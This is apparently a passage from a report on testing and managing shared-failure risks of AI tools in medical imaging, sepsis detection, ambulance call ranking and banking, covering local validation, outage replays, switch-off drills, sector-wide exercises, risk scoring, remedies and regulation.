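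Nearly all AI devices take that route, known as 510(k), which doesn't require prospective tests on people. Lee and colleagues report that 40% of private companies' recalled devices lacked clinical validation, compared with 77.7% for established public companies and 96.9% for smaller public ones. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

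Devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. That doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. The data came from public FDA summaries, which may omit tests that some makers did. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

Recalls are a poor guide to silent failures, because somebody has to notice a fault before the maker can recall the product. A tool with no recalls may be sound, or its users may never have compared its results with the patients' later outcomes. The study also left out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls.

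### What hospitals can check for themselves

Official advice has focused on what developers should show before selling a device. According to Healthcare Brew, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 sets out the data and documents needed to show that an AI device is safe and effective. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the recall study to hospital leaders and suggests they watch more closely for missing validation.

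Researchers have made more specific demands in 2026. Wong and colleagues want every hospital that installs the new sepsis model to test it locally and plan how staff will handle false alarms. Kelly and colleagues call for phased introduction, thresholds adjusted to each site and continuous monitoring. They also want regulators to support this with change control plans agreed in advance. These plans would need to cover changes to scanners as well as to the AI.

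Kelly and colleagues tried part of this at 12 London sites. The AI read new mammograms without affecting anyone's care. After two weeks, it was recalling 11–12% of women at the two services involved, compared with 4–5% for the first human readers. The researchers had set its thresholds with mammograms from about 2016, and both the scanners and the readers' habits had since changed. Raising the thresholds lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

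Two weeks was long enough to detect an excess of recalls, but not to measure how many cancers were missed. Screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the whole run. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a programme needs 150 to 200 such cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to compare AI with human readers to within five percentage points, and that it needs this many for each group of women it wants to check. De Vries and colleagues doubt that many centres could gather enough data or adjust the thresholds themselves.

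How much a hospital can check alone therefore depends on how common the disease is.

| What to check | Who can do it | Time or data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients the AI flags, by scanner and software version | Each hospital | About two weeks |
| Sepsis cases the model catches | Each large hospital | A few months: Michigan had 1,345 cases in four |
| Cancers the AI misses at screening | Several centres together | At least 10,000 examinations per group of women |
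| Interval cancers | A national programme linked to cancer records | Years |

Advice to "validate locally" is realistic for a sepsis AI at a large hospital. In breast screening, even a centre that follows this advice carefully can miss a fault that is detectable only in national data. The centre should watch its flag rate and send its results to the national programme, where someone needs the authority to suspend the AI everywhere.

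### What approval testing would have missed

An approval test runs the AI on a fixed set of records or images with known outcomes. If the test had used Epic's billing codes as the correct answers, the first sepsis model could have passed and still missed two-thirds of the cases that Michigan's researchers counted. Mia could have passed a test that used images from older scanners. The scanner's maker supplied the Scottish upgrade, so the AI's vendor had no change of its own to report or retest.

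Testing the AI alone would also have counted 13 cancers as successes because the AI flagged them. The human reader dismissed them, so the women would have gone home without a diagnosis.

A screening programme can keep some of the protection that a trial's control group provides by having a second human, as well as the AI, read a random sample of mammograms. In the 50-centre example, a 5% sample would include about 200 visible cancers a year, of which the first reader would miss 40. If the second human found 20 of those 40 and the AI found none, the programme would know that the AI had a fault despite its approval. Reading the sample would also keep some humans in practice as second readers.

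It would also help to stagger upgrades. The researchers in Scotland could trace the jump in recalls partly because the scanners had changed software at different times. If all five had changed on the same day, a new group of patients could have explained the jump just as well.

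## Testing an assessment and deciding what to do with it

An assessment is a set of predictions. In the emergency-call example, the regulator predicts that a cloud outage would stop all twelve tools, and that an evening shift of six would fall behind within minutes. If those predictions are wrong, the services may pay for the wrong remedy. A regulator can check them by replaying a past incident, having a second team repeat the work, switching the AI off on purpose, or rehearsing a failure across the whole sector.

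Managers' confidence is a poor substitute for any of these. KPMG (2026) found that more than nine in ten banking executives thought they could withstand a large AI disruption. About half had tested only one such scenario, and more than a quarter had tested none. KPMG sells advice to banks, so it gains when they feel unprepared, but an executive who has never run a test has little basis for judging whether the bank is prepared.

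### Replaying a past incident

On 20 October 2026, a power problem in one Google Cloud zone in London disrupted banks, courts and websites across Britain. Customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and others reported trouble, according to *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026). The app and cards of Revolut, an online bank, were still not fully working at 5 p.m., according to *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026).

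A bank can use that day to test its map. The people who drew the map are told only that the zone lost power. They write down which services would stop, in what order, who would notice first and how long each backup would take to start, then compare their answers with the bank's logs. Suppose they predict that eight services would stop, but the logs show that ten did, including six of the eight. The map lacks four dependencies, and it shows two that either don't exist or have a backup nobody recorded. The four missing dependencies are more urgent because nobody has planned for them.

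The incident must be one the team didn't use to draw the map, or the map will fit it automatically. Press reports are too rough to serve as the record. A customer whose payment fails can't tell whether the bank, the card network or the shop caused it, so a complaint about a bank doesn't show that the bank relied on that zone.

A replay tests only the path that one failure took. The October outage was obvious, so replaying it can't show whether a bank would notice a model that keeps answering but answers badly. To test that, the team could replay the weeks in 2025 when bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse.

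Near misses would be useful too, but regulators may never hear of them. Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* explains that British financial firms must follow new incident-reporting rules from 18 March 2027. Many will have 24 hours to make a first report after deciding that an incident qualifies. The rules don't require firms to report near misses, such as an update that would have stopped payments if an engineer hadn't caught the problem before release.

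### Having a second team repeat the work

A second team should get the same documents and access as the first, but not the first team's map. The overlap between the two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals.

Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so it probably finds about half of all weaknesses. That puts the total at about 30, or

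20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that the teams' blind spots are unrelated. If both teams consist of software engineers, they will tend to find the same software faults and miss the same staffing problems. Their lists will overlap more, the estimated total will fall, and the assessment will look more complete than it is. So the second team should include different kinds of people, such as a night-shift dispatcher or someone from a hospital that receives the patients. Using one language model to draft both maps would also give the teams shared blind spots.

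### Switching the AI off

A planned switch-off shows whether the fallback works with the people on shift. The ambulance service could start on a quiet morning with extra staff. Dispatchers would rank calls by hand while the tool kept running on a screen that only a supervisor could see. If the tool put a call in the top band and the dispatcher didn't, the supervisor would step in at once. The service should decide beforehand when to end the exercise, for instance as soon as any caller has waited three minutes for someone to start on the call.

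A good result on a quiet morning shows little about how the fallback would perform on a busy evening, so the service has to repeat the exercise at busier times. If it considers switching the system off at 100 calls an hour too dangerous even with a supervisor watching, it has learned that its fallback can't cover an outage at that call volume.

An announced switch-off also doesn't test whether staff notice the fault, which is the hardest part. Vesta had a working backup in August 2026, but the health checks that should have triggered it kept passing. The service therefore needs a second drill in which the tool stays on and ranks chest pain too low. It should run this drill in a training room with recorded calls, because a live drill would endanger callers. It should measure the time from the first wrong ranking until the supervisor orders staff to rank calls by hand.

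### Rehearsing a failure across a sector

British finance has long run sector-wide exercises. The Bank of England and the industry run a market-wide simulation called SIMEX, in which firms rehearse their response together. The Bank also runs a voluntary stress test, in which firms model the effects of a disruption and discuss their responses. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* lists the findings of the stress tests. The SIMEX entries below come from Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019), the Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024) and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

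| Exercise | What it simulated | What the organisers published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIMEX, 2018 | A severe cyberattack and a long outage at a globally important bank, with 29 firms taking part | The sector was able to respond |
| Stress test, 2022 | Corrupted data in a retail payment system | Firms should plan to soften the harm, for instance by offering credit, as well as finding another way to pay |
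| SIMEX, 2024 | An infrastructure failure that forces the whole sector to shut down and restart | The announcement gave no findings |
| Stress test, 2024 | Disruption to wholesale financial services | Firms need to understand their part in financial stability, and what disconnecting from shared systems would do |
| SIMEX and stress test, 2026 | Disruption at a cloud provider | Stress-test findings are due in summer 2027 |

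The 2022 test most resembles a silent AI fault, because corrupted data can look normal. Its finding also applies outside finance. For example, an ambulance service that discovers a ranking fault should have a plan for ranking new callers and a plan for the callers it has already ranked too low, such as ringing them all back.

Other exercises have concentrated on attacks. HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes a May 2026 rehearsal for a large cyberattack on all the G7 countries. NERC's information-sharing centre holds GridEx every two years so that North American utilities can practise responding to cyber and physical attacks on the grid. This practice is valuable, but 400,000 home batteries could cause a blackout without any attacker.

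The British programme is now starting to cover AI, also mainly as a cyber threat. The Bank's 2027 stress test will include a scenario about the most capable AI models, and in December 2026 the authorities plan to rehearse how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. Business Quarter describes the 2027 test as covering sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. The announced plans don't include a scenario in which many firms' own AI systems make the same mistake.

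The Bank of England has acknowledged that such a failure is possible. Its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* says that AI is deepening connections across finance through common technologies and providers, at a time when cyber and operational risks have already "risen significantly". When MPs asked for AI-specific stress tests, Breeden replied that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. She also said it was working with other countries on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when they might herd. The simulations are closer to the ten-fund example, but they are research into methods, and firms don't yet have to take such a test.

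Clearing houses offer a good model for testing a shared failure. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays if one side can't. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026), 38 clearing houses around the world rehearsed the default of the same imaginary member at the same time in November 2025. Only a joint exercise can show whether they would all turn to the same firms for help.

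The ambulance regulator can start with the same question on paper, by spending an afternoon reading all twelve fallback plans together. Suppose each plan relies on borrowing five ambulances from a neighbouring region. Each looks sound alone, but in a failure that hits every region, the plans require 60 borrowed ambulances and no region has any to lend.

Firms often can't see such overlaps themselves. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Ministry of Defence took about 120 leaders through a scenario with damaged undersea cables and false satellite-navigation signals. Mondaq's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reports that firms often didn't realise how much they depended on the same things, such as cables, satellites and public databases.

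### Why a risk score can hide a shared failure

Many organisations score each risk in an assessment by rating its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* showed that this method can give the smaller of two risks the higher score. The method does worst when frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and it can then be less accurate than choosing at random. Shared AI failures often fit that pattern.

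In this invented example, a likelihood of 4 means 10 to 100 times a year, and 1 means less than once in ten years. An impact of 2 means that two to five callers wait too long, and 5 means more than 100.

| Failure | How often | Callers delayed each time | Score | Average callers delayed a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tool slows down | Once a month | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 24 |
| All twelve tools fail for a day | Once in 12 years | 600 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 50 |

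The scores rank the slowdown above the shared failure, although the shared failure delays twice as many people on average. This is mostly because the impact scale stops at "more than 100", so 101 delayed callers get the same score of 5 as 600.

Finer scales would fix this example, but each service would still score only its own risks. Twelve services whose tools each fail on 2% of days would send the regulator the same scores whether the tools fail together or on different days.

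Newer schemes are more elaborate. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents to sort failures into 29 groups. Its risk score starts from likelihood times impact, with an exponential function that gives more weight to severe outcomes. It then adjusts the score for the setting, applicable governance rules, technical exposure, deployment conditions and the risk that remains after safeguards. Finally, it combines the evidence statistically and uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random outcomes, to show how bad the worst ones could be.

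The extra weight on severe outcomes should help with the first problem. The second depends on how the simulation draws its outcomes. If it draws each of the twelve tools' failures separately, 100,000 simulated days will almost never include one on which all twelve fail. If a single shared cause brings them all down, there should be about 2,000 such days. None of the five adjustments specifically measures shared suppliers or error correlation, so anyone who uses CORTEX to compare several systems should check whether it draws their failures jointly and where the correlation comes from.

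Like the recalls of medical devices, the incident records behind such a scheme also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

A score can still help sort a long list of local faults. For shared failures, a regulator learns more from a short table of scenarios that shows how many services would fail together, for how long, how many people this would harm, and how uncertain each estimate is.

### Remedies and their costs

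The Singapore Consensus states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and Bengio and colleagues call for stronger incentives to use them. But every remedy has drawbacks, and some depend on other remedies.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit what the AI may do | Harmful actions that nobody has checked | Some of the time the AI would have saved |
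| Release updates in stages | A bad update that reaches everyone at once | Good updates arrive late |
| Stop the AI automatically | A fault that continues unnoticed | False alarms, and a sudden need for people |
| Add a second supplier | Errors or outages peculiar to the first | A second contract, more software to connect, and a rule for disagreements |
| Keep manual capacity | Any loss of the AI | Wages and regular practice |

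Limits on authority can be specific. The ambulance service could let the tool raise the call-handler's rating of a call but never lower it. More callers would then be in the top band, and some ambulances would go to people who are not very ill.

A staged release also delays useful corrections, and this harm is easy to overlook. Suppose an update corrects a fault that makes each tool under-rank one extra emergency a day. If one service tries the update for a week before the other eleven install it, those eleven will under-rank 77 callers whom the update would have helped. The vendor will want a faster route for urgent corrections, but CrowdStrike sent out its faulty file by such a route. One compromise is to shorten the trial to a few hours for urgent corrections but never skip it.

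The value of an automatic stop depends on how much of the work staff can do manually. If six people can't keep up without the tool, stopping the tool replaces a hidden fault with a visible queue. That may still be better, but the service should build up its manual capacity first.

The two most expensive remedies for the ambulance service are a second supplier and more staff. In the earlier example, a call stayed at the bottom of the list only if the tool, a second automatic ranking and a call-handler all got it wrong. Suppose a new supplier for the second ranking cuts the shared fraction of errors from 10% to 5%. Joint failures would then fall from about 2 in 1,000 life-threatening calls to 1 in 1,000, or from about 37 to 18 a year in each service.

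The alternative is to put ten people on the evening shift instead of six. Ten is just enough to stop the queue from growing during an outage with 100 calls an hour. With six, callers wait too long from the twelfth minute on, and about 14 of the people who wait too long in a three-hour outage have life-threatening conditions.

| | Second supplier | Four more staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure it addresses | Wrong rankings | No rankings |
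| Benefit | About 18 fewer missed emergencies a year | About 14 fewer dangerous delays in each long evening outage |
| What could defeat it | Both suppliers trained on the same data | Nobody notices that the rankings are wrong |

On these figures, the extra staff would prevent as much harm as the second supplier only if the service had more than one such outage a year. The extra staff are also expensive, because filling four more places every evening takes about seven full-time employees if each works 220 shifts a year.

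The comparison changes if those four staff have useful work on ordinary evenings. At busy times, the northern region's call-handler falls behind on rereading low-ranked calls. One of the four could take over part of that work, so the staff would help with wrong rankings as well as outages. The second supplier could also help with both, but only if its tool runs on a different cloud service.

The fall from 10% to 5% is an assumption, and the commercial systems described earlier shared about half their errors. The regulator should use recorded calls to measure how much the two tools' errors overlap before any service signs a contract. If the new tool misses nearly all the callers that the old one misses, spending the money on staff would do more good.

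### Deciding whether to change, limit or stop

Before the tests begin, the service should write down which results would make it act, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain a bad result away. For example, it might decide to stop letting the tool put calls at the bottom of the list if the evening shift fails two switch-off exercises in a row.

The service can limit the tool to advice, as a middle option between leaving it alone and removing it. Call-handlers would rank every call themselves, and the tool would only flag calls that it ranks as more urgent than they did. This keeps staff in practice and makes an outage much less dangerous, but it doesn't save labour, and saving labour may have been the reason for buying the tool.

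Stopping use of a tool can also do harm. If dispatchers miss 4% of life-threatening calls when ranking by hand and the tool misses 2%, going back to hand ranking would add about 365 misses a year in each service. An assessor who recommends stopping has to show that the shared failures are likely to do more harm than those added misses. To make that comparison, the assessor needs a measurement of how well people did the job before the tool was introduced.

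### Who can act, and what the rules require

The deployer can change staffing and procedures, the developer can correct the model, and the regulator can set requirements for all twelve services. The Singapore Consensus found that responsibility for AI agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. Bengio and colleagues concluded that none of them can ensure safety alone.

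Customers usually hold the deployer responsible anyway. Neely points out that Revolut answers to its customers for a data centre it doesn't control. British financial regulators gained some direct power over such suppliers on 13 July 2026, when four global cloud providers came under their oversight. Breeden writes that the regime can also cover an AI supplier if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability.

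The European Union's AI Act divides the work between the developer and the deployer. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses, which include ranking emergency calls.

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The developer must consider intended use, foreseeable misuse and what happens after the sale. But the article covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it does not cover the risk from a night shift with two people on duty.

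Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, and send the results to a public authority. These descriptions cover much of exposure and coping capacity, but the article doesn't require deployers to test whether the oversight works or to identify who else relies on the same supplier. It also doesn't require the authority to combine the assessments it receives.

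It also applies to few of the cases in the preceding sections. Public bodies and private providers of public services must comply, as must firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The article exempts AI used in running critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, and doesn't cover AI for reading mammograms that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The Act as a whole excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

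None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Under its Map function, an organisation records the system's purpose and setting, the people it may affect and the risks from every component, including those bought from others. These records should be enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead. The organisation also estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, but if it does this one impact at a time, it can miss a shared failure, just as a risk matrix does. Muhammad and colleagues criticise the framework for offering no scoring method, although a score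 that ignored correlation would still miss shared failures.

A firm could comply with Articles 9 and 27 and follow Map without learning how many of its neighbours would fail on the same day, so the regulator has to ask for that information separately. In the ambulance example, the regulator could require each service to submit its supplier inventory, its fallback plan and the result of its last switch-off exercise in a common format.

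### A checklist for judging an assessment

A reviewer can put these questions to the people who wrote the assessment and ask for the evidence if any answer is vague.

1. What losses does the assessment try to prevent, and who chose them?
2. Which people and suppliers did the team leave off the map, and why?
3. Who else uses the same model, data, cloud service or contractor, and how does the team know?
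4. Did anyone measure whether the systems err on the same cases, or did the team assume that they don't?
5. How would staff learn that the AI is wrong while it still appears to be working?
6. When did the current staff last do the job without the AI, and how busy were they?
7. Does the fallback rely on help from organisations that the same failure would hit?
8. Which past incident did the team replay, and what did the map get wrong?
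9. Which numbers come from measurements and which are guesses, and would a different guess change the decision?
10. Who can limit or stop the AI tonight, and what result would make them do it?
11. Which update, staffing change or new supplier would make the assessment out of date?
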